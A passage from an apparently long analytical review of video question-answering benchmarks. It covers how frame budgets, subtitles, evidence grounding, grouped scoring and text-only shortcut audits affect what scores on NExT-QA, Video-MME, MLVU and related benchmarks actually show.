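Now suppose a model answers every four-option question correctly if it gets a frame of the event, and guesses otherwise. On questions about one five-second event, it would score about 30% with 32 frames and 83% with 384. The model interprets each frame equally well in both tests, so a wrong answer with 32 frames is poor evidence that it misunderstood the video, although it is still a failure for anyone who runs the model with 32 frames.

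Sparse sampling does much less harm when the evidence lasts longer. If 891 seconds of evidence were continuous, about 12 of the 32 frames would fall within it. *MLVU* (Zhou, Shu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with videos from three minutes to over two hours long, reports a large contrast of this kind. With 16 frames, the model InternVL-2 correctly answered 85.7% of questions about a video's overall topic, but only 15.0% of questions about how often an action occurred, for which random guessing would get 16.7%. Counting is harder for other reasons too, but a model can't count events that fall between the frames it sees.

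### Unequal budgets in one table

The table shows some of Fu and colleagues' 2024 results on Video-MME's long videos, without subtitles.

| | Frames per long video | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Max | 4 | 48.9 |
| VILA-1.5 | 8 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4V | 10 | 53.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | 32 | 44.3 |
| ST-LLM | 64 | 31.3 |
| GPT-4o | 384 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | One every two seconds, about 1,230 | 67.4 |

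Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 2.1 points higher than GPT-4o, but it was given about three times as many frames. With 900 questions, a gap that small could also be due to chance, so the table doesn't show which model understood long videos better.

GPT-4o's lead of almost 12 points over GPT-4V on Video-MME is even harder to interpret, because GPT-4o got 38 times as many frames. When Zhou and colleagues gave each model 16 frames on MLVU, GPT-4o led by only 2.5 points, 45.8% to 43.3%. Giving GPT-4o 256 frames raised its score to 54.5%. MLVU has different questions, but these results suggest that much of the gap on Video-MME came from the extra frames.

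More frames don't guarantee a better score. Qwen-VL-Max scored much higher than ST-LLM with only four frames, about ten minutes apart. But its score is close to the 47.0% that GPT-4o got on the whole of Video-MME without any video, so the four frames may have contributed very little.

Giving every model the same number of frames would make the comparison more even, but it would hold back models built to handle thousands. *LongVideoBench* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead lists each model with the number of frames at which it scores best, or the number its provider recommends or allows. Its ranking compares what each system can achieve at its best, so it can reasonably differ from a ranking of how well models use the same amount of visual evidence.

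### Subtitles and audio

Fu and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro with subtitles and with audio. Accuracy is in percent.

| | Frames only | Frames and subtitles | Frames and audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short videos | 81.7 | 84.5 | 83.6 |
| Medium videos | 74.3 | 81.0 | 79.5 |
| Long videos | 67.4 | 77.4 | 73.6 |

Gemini's ten-point gain from subtitles on the long videos probably came mostly from spoken information that the frames don't show, such as names and explanations. Subtitles can also make up for missing frames, but Gemini already had one frame for every two seconds of these videos.

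Gemini got all the subtitles, which average about 6,500 words for a long video, while the other models got only the lines that matched their frames, so a model with ten frames got ten lines. The "with subtitles" column thus favours models with large frame budgets, because they get more subtitles as well as more frames. On long videos, subtitles raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 65.3% to 72.1% but lowered Qwen-VL-Max's from 48.9% to 47.0%. Of the 900 videos, 156 have no subtitles.

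A model that has the transcript can answer some questions about what a lecturer argued by reading alone. Providing the transcript is reasonable when testing whether a model can use a video as people do, with the sound on, but correct answers are then weak evidence that it can follow what happens on screen. Fu and colleagues don't report a test with subtitles but no frames, which would show how much of Gemini's 77.4% depended on the pictures.

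Audio helped Gemini less than subtitles did, even though it carries tone, music and other sounds as well as speech. It made no difference to Gemini's accuracy on videos of artistic performances in any length band, although sound might seem most important there. Either few of those questions depend on sound or Gemini couldn't use it.

Each setting is evidence of a different ability:

| What the model gets | What a high score can show |
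|---|---|
| A few evenly spaced frames | It recognises the general scene and makes good guesses about the rest |
| Closely spaced frames without sound | It can find and combine visual evidence |
| Frames and subtitles | It can combine pictures with speech, or answer from the transcript alone |
| Frames and audio | It can combine pictures with sound, or answer from the sound alone |

Sound can matter far more than the number of frames a model sees. *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026) tested six models with 64, 128 and 256 frames per film. Adding frames improved scores by at most 4.5 points and made some models worse, while access to audio made roughly ten times as much difference.

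### Whether falling scores show weak memory

Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy without subtitles fell by 14.3 points from short to long videos. Fu and colleagues say this highlights a weakness in "capturing long-range temporal relationships". That would follow only if the questions about long and short videos were otherwise alike.

Video-MME's short and long videos differ in more than length. The long videos have more reasoning questions, and their median certificate is 34 times as long. The options for a question average 31 words in total, compared with 17 for short videos. Gemini also got half as many frames per second for long videos. Fu and colleagues list harder tasks, sparser frames and the difficulty of handling a long input as causes of the decline in accuracy, but their results don't show how much each contributes.

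Comparing scores across benchmarks doesn't isolate the effect of video length. *OmniVideo-R1* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-4o at 71.9% on Video-MME and 30.8% on LVBench, where the videos are about four times as long, but the questions also differ and the paper doesn't give the frame budgets. On OmniVideoBench, which the paper also covers, accuracy doesn't always fall with length. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.8% on videos of up to a minute, 64.4% on videos of one to five minutes and 55.9% on videos of 10 to 30 minutes.

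Zhou and colleagues ran a better-controlled test, using the same kinds of question with videos of three, six and ten minutes. For some tasks, annotators had marked where the evidence was, so the team could vary the amount of footage around it. For others, the team inserted short clips into unrelated videos of the required length. Accuracy tended to fall as the videos got longer, and one model, Video-LLaMA-2, was close to chance at ten minutes.

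This removes much of the difference in question types, but not the difference in sampling. Video-LLaMA-2 gets 16 frames per video, so the gap between frames grows from about 11 seconds in a three-minute video to 38 seconds in a ten-minute one. The model may have failed because the frames it received didn't contain the evidence.

They also found that LongVA and Video-XL, two models designed for long videos, did about equally well wherever the evidence was. This counts against simple forgetting in those models, because losing track of early frames should make a model do worse when the evidence comes near the start. Models designed for short videos were more sensitive to its position.

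The best sign that long input is itself a problem comes from MLVU's "needle" questions, each about a short clip inserted into a long video. GPT-4o got a frame every two seconds, so it almost certainly got at least one frame of most inserted clips, but it answered only 64.8% of the 355 development-set questions correctly (chance is 25%), according to the supplement to *MLVU*. Some of the questions may simply have been hard for it, and its accuracy on the same clips without the surrounding footage would show how much of the shortfall was due to length.

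### Frame budgets in 2025 and 2026

Models from 2023 often couldn't use extra frames. On EgoSchema, InternVideo scored 31.4% with 10 frames and 32.1% with 90. mPLUG-Owl scored 31.1% with five frames, its best result, but only 20.0%, the chance rate, with 30. These results don't show that EgoSchema's questions need only a few frames, because both models got most of them wrong.

More recent models do gain from extra frames on Video-MME. *MEDR* (2026) describes a method that picks informative frames from a video without using the question. With this method, halving the budget from 64 frames to 32 lowered accuracy by 3.5 points for both models tested, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. At 64 frames, the method raised their accuracy by only 1.8 and 1.3 points over the best comparable alternative. Researchers who compare two selection methods at different budgets could easily mistake the effect of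 the budget for the effect of the method.

The best number of frames can also differ from question to question. Luo, Guo and Li (2026), in *FrameRouter*, ran Qwen3.5-397B on Video-MME-v2 with 48, 64 and 96 frames. Of the questions the model got wrong with 64 frames, it got 29.8% right with at least one of the other two settings. Using 48 frames corrected about as many of these errors as using 96, and 96 frames also led to new mistakes.

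Part of that 29.8% is probably luck. Chance accuracy on Video-MME-v2 is about 12.7%, so two fresh random guesses would rescue

1 − 0.873² ≈ 24%

of any set of wrong answers. A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so luck probably explains less than this. Running the model again with 64 slightly different frames would show how much.

Luo and colleagues' method for choosing a frame budget provides stronger evidence that questions differ in how many frames they need. A language model sets the budget from only the question and its options. For example, it tends to choose 96 frames for questions about counting or order and 48 for those about a single detail. With subtitles, the method raised accuracy from 48.9% to 53.3%. The average stayed at exactly 64 frames, so the improvement can't come from using more frames overall.

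Their comparison with other models still uses different frame counts, as Video-MME's did in 2024. Gemini 3 Pro scored 66.1% with one frame per second and GPT-5 scored 55.6% with 50 frames, while the other models received 64. The gap between Gemini and GPT-5 therefore reflects differences in both the models and the frames they received.

### Systems that search the video

Another way to choose frames is to search for the evidence first. The agent in *Deep Video Discovery* (2025), for example, uses tools to search a long video for the parts that matter to the question. The system in *Hierarchical Long Video Understanding with Audiovisual Entity Cohesion and Agentic Search* (2026) takes 30 frames from a segment, one per second, when it needs a closer description. It will almost certainly catch a five-second event if it chooses the right segment, but if it chooses the wrong one, it may fail however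 well it interprets the frames.

Zhou and colleagues tested a simpler form of search, in which they split videos into clips and gave models the ones most relevant to the question. Every model improved on questions about a single detail, so finding the evidence had evidently been part of the difficulty. The models improved little at counting actions and got worse at putting actions in order and at questions about the whole video. For those questions, a few relevant clips can leave out much of the evidence.

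Search doesn't guarantee a large advantage. Gaia, the search system that Piercy and colleagues tested, scored only slightly higher than Gemini 3.6 Flash on LVBench's corrected answers.

A search system's frame budget is also harder to state. *Caption-once, Frames-on-Demand* describes a system that captions the video once, then fetches frames for questions that need them. Counting only the fetched frames would leave out everything the system processed to write the captions. A fair comparison would count both, though the captioning work can be divided among all the questions about the same video.

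Agents also differ in their use of sound. *Deep Video Discovery* and *Hierarchical Long Video Understanding* both report results on Video-MME's 900 questions about long videos. The first leaves out subtitles to focus on understanding the video itself, while the second uses the audio when it is in English. The second could therefore score higher because of what people say in the videos, even if its search for visual evidence were no better.

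## Checking the evidence and the consistency of answers

Search systems have to find the relevant part of a video before they can answer, but the usual score depends only on the option they choose. Researchers have tried to learn more by also having the model point to the part of the video that supports its answer, a task known as grounding, or by scoring its answers to several linked questions jointly.

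### Marking the evidence in NExT-QA

*Can I Trust Your Answer?* (2024), by Xiao, Yao and colleagues, introduced NExT-GQA, which adds time labels to NExT-QA, a benchmark created by a team Xiao had also led. NExT-GQA leaves out the descriptive questions because their answers, such as where a scene takes place, are often visible throughout the video.

Thirty undergraduates spent about two months marking where the evidence appears in the videos for the causal and temporal questions in the validation and test sets. At least two people marked each question, and a further check settled the start and end times. They produced 10,531 time segments for 8,911 questions, and almost 90% of the questions have only one segment. On average, a segment lasts about 7 seconds in a video of about 40 seconds. The training questions have no time labels, so a model has to learn to locate evidence with only the questions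 and answers as supervision.

One video shows why the labels are useful. In it, a boy takes a present to the sofa, unwraps it and throws the paper on the floor. Xiao and colleagues tested a text-only model, a model with one frame and a model with 32 frames, and all three correctly answered that he went to the sofa to unwrap the present. But when asked why there was torn wrapping paper near the sofa, all three chose "man tears it" instead of the correct "boy threw it there". The same few seconds of video support both correct answers, so the models probably relied on the usual links between presents and unwrapping, and between "torn" and "tears".

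### How often the video model agreed with the text-only model

The 32-frame model, Temp[CLIP], scored 63.2% on NExT-QA, and the text-only model scored 49.3%. The text-only model was right on 66% of the questions that Temp[CLIP] got right, and wrong on 79% of the questions that Temp[CLIP] got wrong.

These two percentages are one finding, since either can be calculated from the other and the two accuracies. Some overlap in correct answers is also unavoidable, because even a video model with a perfect score would share 49.3% of its correct answers with this text-only model.

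The two models chose the same option on 62.5% of all questions. Both were right on about 42%, so they chose the same wrong option on about 21%. Both were wrong on about 29%, and if they had picked independently among the four wrong options, they would have matched on only about 7% of all questions. Temp[CLIP]'s mistakes therefore followed the text much more closely than chance would explain, although a few of the matches may come from faulty labels.

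### Scoring the evidence

Xiao and colleagues used two measures of how well the part of the video a model points to matches the marked segment:

intersection over prediction (IoP) = overlap / length of the model's segment

intersection over union (IoU) = overlap / total time covered by either segment

Suppose the marked evidence in a 40-second video runs from 10 to 17 seconds.

| The model points to | IoP | IoU |
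|---|---|---|
| 12 to 14 seconds | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 8 to 20 seconds | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| The whole video | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Xiao and colleagues preferred IoP because any moment that establishes the answer should count as evidence. Their main score, grounded accuracy, is the percentage of questions for which the model answers correctly and its segment has an IoP of at least 0.5.

FrozenBiLM, the model with the best ordinary accuracy, answered 69.1% of the questions correctly, but its grounded accuracy was 15.8%. The paper's introduction describes this as 16% of the correct answers, but under the paper's definition and in its results table, the figure is a share of all questions, so about 23% of FrozenBiLM's correct answers were grounded. In a study of a tenth of the test data, people answered 93.3% of the questions correctly and had a grounded accuracy of 82.1%, so 88% of their correct answers were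 grounded.

FrozenBiLM's result is even weaker than it looks, because IoP is generous to short segments. The marked evidence takes up about 21% of a video on average, so a randomly chosen instant would fall within it about 21% of the time. A model with FrozenBiLM's accuracy that pointed to random instants would have a grounded accuracy of about

0.691 × 0.21 ≈ 14.5%

This is only slightly below FrozenBiLM's actual score. The paper's own random baseline always selected the whole video and the same answer option, so its score of 1.7% was much easier to beat.

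Finding the right moment also made little difference to FrozenBiLM's answers. Calculated from the published figures, its accuracy was about 71% on questions where it found the marked evidence and 68% on the others. For people, the corresponding figures are 95% and 81%.

### Whether attention shows what a model used

FrozenBiLM doesn't output the location of its evidence, so Xiao and colleagues inferred it from the model's attention, the weights it uses to combine information from different parts of its input. They took a stretch of video around the frame with the highest weight.

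However, a high attention weight doesn't show that a frame decided the answer. A model can also pass information from one frame to another before the final step. FrozenBiLM's near-random result might therefore mean that attention is a poor guide to the evidence the model used. Xiao and colleagues themselves suspect that attention in models of this type is biased towards the text.

Another of their experiments avoids the problem by changing the frames the model gets. The table shows accuracy in percent.

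| Input | Temp[CLIP] | FrozenBiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 50.3 | 56.7 |
| Frames from the whole video | 59.4 | 69.1 |
| Only frames from the marked evidence | 59.8 | 68.5 |
| Only frames from outside it | 59.1 | 68.2 |

Video added 12.4 points to FrozenBiLM's text-only score, and 11.5 of those points remained after the researchers removed the segments marked as evidence. The models evidently didn't need those segments for most of their correct answers. The 32 frames used in the normal setting covered almost all the marked segments, so poor frame coverage can't explain the small drop.

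The models may still have used visual evidence, because the remaining frames usually show the same people and places and may contain clues that the annotators didn't mark. A later frame of the boy beside an open present, for example, would be good evidence that he went to the sofa to unwrap it. But the experiment shows that models can reach high accuracy on these questions without finding the moment that people consider decisive.

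### Models that state a time

Newer models can give the location of their evidence. In *TOGA*, Gupta, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write an answer followed by a start and end time. They had no human time labels, so they made their own by cutting segments out of videos and using the model to describe them. They then added a final training stage for consistency. If the model outputs that a boy plays with a toy between two times, it should give the same answer when asked what happens between those times. Without this stage, average IoU fell from 24.4% to 12.1%.

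The table combines results from Gupta and colleagues with the earlier ones, in percent.

| | Segment with an IoP of at least 0.5 | Grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenBiLM, from its attention | 22.1 | 15.8 |
| LLoVi | 36.9 | 24.3 |
| Grounded-VideoLLM | 34.4 | 26.7 |
| TOGA | 40.6 | 24.6 |
| People | 86.2 | 82.1 |

TOGA found the marked evidence almost twice as often as choosing instants at random would, so it was doing more than guessing. Its grounded accuracy was still lower than that of Grounded-VideoLLM, which was trained on time labels from other datasets. The answer format may have contributed, because TOGA wrote its answers without seeing the options, and GPT-3.5 then matched each answer to the closest option.

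TOGA's grounded accuracy was lowest on questions about what happened before or after another event, at about 18%, compared with 26% on "why" questions. It also outputs only one time span per answer, so it can't mark evidence scattered across a video.

A stated time still doesn't prove that the model used that part of the video to answer. A model could guess from the text that the boy wanted to unwrap his present, then look for the unwrapping. Its answer would count as grounded, and the time would help someone check it. To find out whether the answer depended on the footage, a researcher would have to remove or change that segment and ask the question again.

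### Four linked questions per video

*Video-MME-v2*, from April 2026, takes the other approach. It has four linked questions about each of its 800 videos, which average 10.4 minutes. Each question has at least one wrong option that is meant to fit part of the evidence but contradict a detail.

Twelve annotators spent about 2,200 hours on the benchmark, and 50 reviewers spent about 1,100 more, which comes to roughly an hour per question. Over 80% of the videos came out in 2025 or later, and the team excluded classic films and videos by the most popular creators. Both measures make it less likely that a model has seen the videos in training.

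The questions have three levels. Level 1 is about finding and combining information, such as the colour of an assassin's cloak. Level 2 adds time, with questions about order, change and causes. Level 3 covers plots, social behaviour and physical reasoning, such as following a ball hidden under one of several shells.

Some groups of four test consistency. They cover one ability from several sides, for example by asking for the number of players in a frame, the kinds of action in a clip, the number of times an action occurs and the number of segments in the whole video. If a model gets N of the four questions right, the group's score is

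(N/4)²

In a group of four questions, one correct answer earns 0.06 of a point, two earn 0.25, three earn 0.56 and four earn the full point. This scoring greatly reduces the reward for luck. Random guessing among eight options gets 12.5% of the questions right but would average a group score of only about 4 out of 100.

Other groups of questions test coherence by following the steps of an argument. If a character fakes a death, the questions might cover the signs of death, the details that don't fit, the purpose of the trick and the conclusion. Only the correct answers before the first mistake count. The paper doesn't say whether the scorer then squares the result, but the *Video-MME-v2* project page implies that it does.

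Scoring that stops at the first mistake can give no credit for a later answer that is correct and based on the video, because later answers don't always depend on earlier ones. For example, a viewer might miss the early clues to the faked death but work it out from seeing the character alive in the final scene.

At publication, Gemini 3 Pro had the best model score, 49.4 out of 100, compared with 90.7 for people. It scored 64.0, 50.0 and 40.6 on the three levels. The paper argues that errors in finding information and following time carry over into complex reasoning. This is plausible, but the levels use different questions, so scores could fall just because each level is harder than the last. People's scores also fell, from 94.8 to 87.9. Without sound, Gemini did slightly better on level 2 than on level 1.

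### What the fall from 66.1 to 49.4 means

Gemini 3 Pro answered 66.1% of the questions correctly but had a group score of 49.4. According to the paper, this drop shows that even the best models often fail to answer related questions consistently. However, a calculation that isn't in the paper suggests that most of the drop comes from the squaring used to compute the group score.

Suppose a model answers every question correctly with probability p, and its answers are independent, so that getting one right doesn't make it any more likely to get the others right. The number of correct answers in a group of four then has a mean of 4p and a variance of 4p(1 − p). The expected value of (N/4)² is

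p² + p(1 − p) / 4

For Gemini, p = 0.661, so this is 0.437 + 0.056 = 0.493, or 49.3 out of 100. The table gives the same calculation for people and other models, all with sound or subtitles.

| | Accuracy (%) | Reported score, all groups | Reported score, consistency groups | Expected with independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.9 | 90.7 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1 | 49.4 | 50.8 | 49.3 |
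| Gemini 3 Flash | 61.1 | 42.5 | 44.9 | 43.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 60.5 | 43.3 | 43.7 | 42.6 |
| GPT-5 | 55.6 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 37.1 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 24.0 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 10.3 |

Every reported score on the consistency groups is within two points of what accuracy alone predicts. Gemini would have scored 66.1 if it had got each group either entirely right or entirely wrong, so its correct answers are spread across many groups. But this would be expected if the four questions were separate tasks of similar difficulty. For example, a model that can count the players in a frame may not be able to count the segments of a video.

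The paper also divides the group score by accuracy and treats the result as a measure of robustness. This ratio is about 75% for Gemini and 40% for LLaVA-Video-7B. If a model with accuracy p answered each question independently, the ratio would be (1 + 3p) / 4, which gives 75% and 43% for these two models. The ratio therefore mostly restates accuracy.

The same problem affects claims of improvement. *MeSD* (October 2026), a paper on training video models, reports that its method raised a seven-billion-parameter model's group score without subtitles from 7.9 to 12.7, and presents this as evidence of stronger performance on grouped questions. But accuracy also rose, from 21.3% to 28.4%, and that alone would be expected to add 4.4 of the 4.8 points.

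The calculation assumes that all questions are equally hard. If some groups are harder than others, the expected score rises. If questions within a group differ in difficulty, it falls. These effects could hide some real consistency or inconsistency. The calculation also uses each model's accuracy on the whole benchmark, which may differ from its accuracy on the consistency groups.

Most importantly, the formula doesn't apply to the coherence groups. The *Video-MME-v2* page for EvalScope, a program for running benchmarks, lists 1,124 questions of this type, which make up 281 of the 800 groups. If only the correct answers before the first mistake count and the result is squared, the expected score is

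(p + 3p² + 5p³ + 7p⁴) / 16

For Gemini, the expected score is 29.7, but the reported coherence score is 47.0. Even without squaring, the expected score would be only 39.4. Gemini's answers in these groups are therefore more coherent than independent answers to equally hard questions would be.

Part of the reason is that the first questions are easier, so a model's mistakes tend to come late. If Gemini's accuracy on the four questions were 85%, 70%, 60% and 50%, the expected score with squaring would rise to about 35, still well below 47.0. The rest of the gap could come from Gemini following some chains of reasoning from start to finish and failing early on others.

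Scores on the coherence groups can also distinguish models with similar accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly higher than Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro in accuracy and on the consistency groups, but Doubao scored 42.5 on the coherence groups and Flash 38.2. This difference is more informative than the drop from accuracy to group score, although it may partly reflect which model does better on the easier first questions.

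### Sound, subtitles and extended reasoning

On *Video-MME-v2*, adding sound raised Gemini 3 Pro's group score from 38.2 to 49.4, and adding subtitles instead raised GPT-5's from 26.4 to 37.0. People took the test with sound, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores from pictures alone.

The paper also concludes that open models rely more on subtitles than commercial ones do, but that conclusion depends on how one measures the loss. Gemini's accuracy fell 9.3 points without sound, from 66.1% to 56.8%. The open model Qwen3-VL-235B lost 9.5 points without subtitles, from 43.3% to 33.8%. The open model lost a larger share of its score mainly because it started from a lower one, and squaring makes the difference in shares look bigger.

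Several of the models can write out extended reasoning before they answer. Extended reasoning raised Qwen3.5-122B's group score by 5.8 points with subtitles and 3.8 without them. Accuracy also rose more with subtitles, by 5.9 points compared with 3.5, so squaring doesn't fully explain the difference. KimiVL-16B's score fell by 3.3 points in both settings, so subtitles didn't help every model reason better. Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell by 0.6 points without subtitles, which is too little to mean much with 800 groups.

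The paper takes the larger gains with subtitles as a sign that models rely too heavily on language when they reason. But subtitles give a model more information to reason about, such as who accused whom and what a character planned to do, so a model that reasoned equally well about words and pictures could show the same pattern.

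## Comparing scores between benchmarks and over time

Researchers have used different models, prompts and samples to look for shortcuts in video benchmarks, so their findings are hard to compare. Song and colleagues ran the same tests on 115 benchmarks, including NExT-QA, Perception Test and Video-MME, but not STAR.

### How a benchmark "breaks"

They counted 605 video benchmarks released in five years and found public data for 342. From these they kept the English multiple-choice benchmarks that don't require sound, and usually took 300 questions from each. They then ran "attackers", which are models or simple rules that try to answer without the full video. There are five levels of attack, and the attackers get more information at each level than at the one before.

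| Level | What the attacker can use | Benchmarks that break here |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The answer options alone | 17 |
| Text | The question as well | 13 |
| Pool | Other questions with their answers | 5 |
| Frame | One frame, or a caption for each of 32 frames | 27 |
| Order | 32 shuffled frames, or a tenth of the video | 15 |
| None | – | 38 |

A benchmark's exploitability at a given level is

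exploitability = accuracy of the best attacker so far − chance accuracy

The benchmark breaks at the first level where

exploitability ≥ reference accuracy − chance accuracy − 5 points

Chance accuracy appears on both sides of the rule and cancels out, so an attacker breaks a benchmark if it comes within five points of the reference accuracy. For most benchmarks, the reference is the accuracy of Gemini 3.5 Flash with 32 frames. If the reference model scores 70%, a blind model that scores 56% doesn't break the benchmark, but a caption reader that scores 66% does.

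Some benchmarks have obvious faults that make it possible to answer questions correctly without watching the video. On ExAct, a benchmark of expert comments on physical skills, Claude Opus 5 chose the correct option for 240 of 300 questions without seeing the questions or the videos. In one item, the correct option was the only one that used "participant" instead of "player". On TimeScope, a benchmark of long videos, two videos of different lengths have the same question about what a girl does after getting coffee, and the same answer. Copying the answer from the first therefore gets the second right.

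In total, 35 benchmarks broke before any attacker saw a frame or caption.

### NExT-QA, Perception Test and Video-MME

The table gives accuracy in percent, except in the last two rows.

| | NExT-QA | Perception Test | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 20.0 | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| Question and options | 59.0 | 45.0 | 56.7 |
| One frame | 75.3 | 62.0 | 56.7 |
| Captions of 32 frames | 78.3 | 65.7 | 65.0 |
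| Reference, 32 frames | 83.3 | 74.7 | 70.2 |
| Near-duplicate questions (%) | 7.1 | 77.4 | 5.3 |
| Verdict | Breaks at the frame level | Survives | Breaks |

Captions undermine NExT-QA's validity because a model can use them to rule out wrong options. One question is why a blade in a video stops moving, and the correct answer is that a man stopped it. Three of the other options involve a baby, a lady or a girl, none of whom appear in the captions. Claude Opus 5 could therefore rule out those three, which left only the man and a flat battery.

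The caption reader scored exactly five points below the reference, a gap of 15 questions out of 300. NExT-QA would have passed this level if the caption reader had made one more mistake. It would probably have failed the next level anyway, since Qwen3-VL-8B scored 84% with shuffled frames.

Perception Test passes by a similarly small margin. It is one of 13 perception benchmarks that passed but isn't among the ten with the largest margins, so it passed by at most 1.4 points, or about four questions. With 300 questions, either benchmark's result could have gone the other way by chance. The blind scores are a more useful comparison, at 39 points above chance on NExT-QA and only 12 on Perception Test.

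On Video-MME, accuracy from captions is 5.2 points below the reference, just outside the limit. However, Gemini's accuracy with shuffled frames was about 105% of its accuracy with ordered ones, so the benchmark apparently doesn't require models to use frame order. This is a minor weakness, because Video-MME mostly asks about facts, objects and events that don't depend on frame order.

It is also doubtful that answering from captions counts as a shortcut, because 32 captions in the right order can convey much of what happened in the video. A model's success with them suggests that the questions don't need fine visual detail, but they may still need evidence from the video.

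### How far to trust the verdicts

A benchmark can break simply because it is too hard for the reference model. LongTimeScope, which hides short clips in very long videos, breaks at the option level. Chance is 17%, and the reference model scored 16% with 32 frames and 19% with 128. Subtracting five points from 19% gives a threshold of 14%, which random guessing would exceed. Claude Opus 5 scored 45% with 600 frames, so the questions were answerable for a model that saw enough of the video.

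The choice of reference model also matters for Video-MME. Claude Opus 5 scored 81% on it with 32 frames, 11 points above the reference model. If Claude Opus 5 were the reference instead, Gemini's score of about 74% with shuffled frames would be more than five points lower than the reference score, and Video-MME would probably not be excluded.

Song and colleagues repeated the count under other rules:

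| Rule | Break before any visual input | Survive every level |
|---|---|---|
| Main audit, 5-point tolerance | 35 | 38 |
| 3-point tolerance | 33 | 45 |
| 8-point tolerance | 49 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5 as the reference | 31 | 48 |
| Only attacks relevant to each benchmark's claim | 29 | 53 |

The last row excludes order attacks on benchmarks that don't claim to test time, and blind attacks on those that test knowledge. Between 29 and 49 benchmarks break under attacks that use no visual input, so the finding that many benchmarks have serious text shortcuts is fairly secure. The number of benchmarks that survive is much less certain, ranging from 19 to 53.

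Surviving also means only that these particular attackers failed. A stronger blind model could break a benchmark that passed in 2026.

According to the audit, newer benchmarks also break earlier. Thirty of the 89 benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 (34%) broke before any visual input, compared with five of the 26 older ones (19%). The difference of about 15 points has a margin of error of roughly 18 points either way, so it could be due to chance.

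A narrower comparison gives better support, since the text and pool levels broke 17 of the newer benchmarks but only one of the older ones. Song and colleagues suggest that language models, which now often write or edit the questions, leave clues in the text. This is plausible, but the audit doesn't compare human-written benchmarks with similar model-written ones.

### The 840 hardest questions

The audit also produced Video-Index, a set of 840 questions from 76 of the benchmarks. The team first removed duplicates and questions that small Qwen models could answer, with or without the video, which left about 62,000 of 381,614 questions. It then took the 3,000 on which the attackers had done worst, at most one per video, and chose 210 for each of four groups: perception; time; space and physics; and reasoning and knowledge.

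This kind of selection raises the share of questions with wrong labels. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer marked as correct. The filters, which remove questions a model answers correctly, take out 76% of the sound questions but only a quarter of the faulty ones, because a model rarely picks the wrong answer that is marked as correct. That leaves 228 sound questions and about 38 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 14%.

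Claude Opus 5 checked the marked answers, first against 32 frames and then against up to 512. This should remove many wrong labels, but the model was given the marked answers and may have accepted some wrong ones that looked plausible. One question that passed this check is how many price tags someone touched after closing a drawer. The marked answer is four, but all three leading AI agents answered one. Either the agents missed the same three touches or the label is wrong, and a person could settle it by watching the five-minute video.

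The table gives accuracy on Video-Index in percent. Systems with tools could choose frames, crop them and zoom in.

| | With video | Without video |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.5 | 1.4 |
| Molmo2-8B, the best open model | 19.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.8 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 54.7 | 23.9 |
| Claude Opus 5, with tools | 70.6 | 24.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with tools | 71.5 | 20.7 |
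| GPT-6 Astra, with tools | 79.3 | 18.7 |
| Human volunteers | 55.0 | 17.5 |

All nine open models scored below 20%, the score expected from random guessing with five options. These results understate how well the models understand video, because the team chose questions that small open models had failed, and similar models tend to fail the same ones. Qwen3-VL-8B was one of the models used to filter the questions, so the team leaves it out when comparing rankings. The selection also explains part of the gap of almost 38 points between Claude and the best open model.

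Using Claude to check the questions could also have favoured Claude, since a question was more likely to be kept if Claude could confirm its answer. GPT-6 Astra still scored higher, so any such advantage wasn't enough to put Claude first.

The human score is hard to interpret. All four group scores are multiples of 4%, which would fit a test of 25 questions per group. If so, the margin of error for all 100 questions would be about ten points. People may also have missed small details in long videos that an agent with a zoom tool can inspect, and any wrong labels would have lowered their score.

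Video-Index separates models well. The spread of models' scores was 10.8 times the variation that comes from the choice of questions, against 3.7 times for the median source benchmark. A large spread is useful for ranking systems, but because the selection helped create it, it doesn't show how much better one system is than another on ordinary videos.

### Repeated questions and shared videos

In 63 of the audited benchmarks, at least half the questions are near-duplicates, meaning that they are worded almost the same way. Their videos can be completely different, as in Perception Test. Song and colleagues removed only 1.1% of the sampled items as true duplicates, which have the same video, options and answer and nearly the same question.

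To combine the variety of the questions with that of the videos, they used the Vendi score. It starts from a table of similarities between every pair of items. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of that table divided by the number of items, the score is

exp(−Σ λ log λ)

A set of 200 identical items would score 1, and a set of 200 items with nothing in common would score 200. NExT-QA scores 52, Video-MME 53, Perception Test 32 and ExAct 4.

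These figures measure how varied the questions are, not how statistically precise the scores are. Two questions can look alike but be hard for different models, in which case both add information. Repeated questions do affect scores, though. Giving less weight to questions with many near-duplicates changed accuracy by more than one point on 93 benchmarks.

Benchmarks also share videos and questions. About a tenth of the sampled items use a video that also appears in another benchmark. PAI-Bench-U and PhysicalAI, two benchmarks of physical reasoning, had 191 questions in common in samples of about 300. Models scored almost the same on both, but because of the overlap, one score provides little independent confirmation of the other.

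Another experiment shows how much a model could gain from such overlap. The attackers had access to questions and answers but no video. The table shows how many percentage points above chance the best attacker scored.

| | Answers from the same benchmark | Answers from other benchmarks too |
|---|---|---|
| Perception Test | 15.9 | 16.8 |
| Video-MME | 18.5 | 31.1 |
| MVBench | 9.1 | 22.3 |
| LVBench | 4.4 | 38.2 |
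| VideoEval-Pro | 7.1 | 68.4 |

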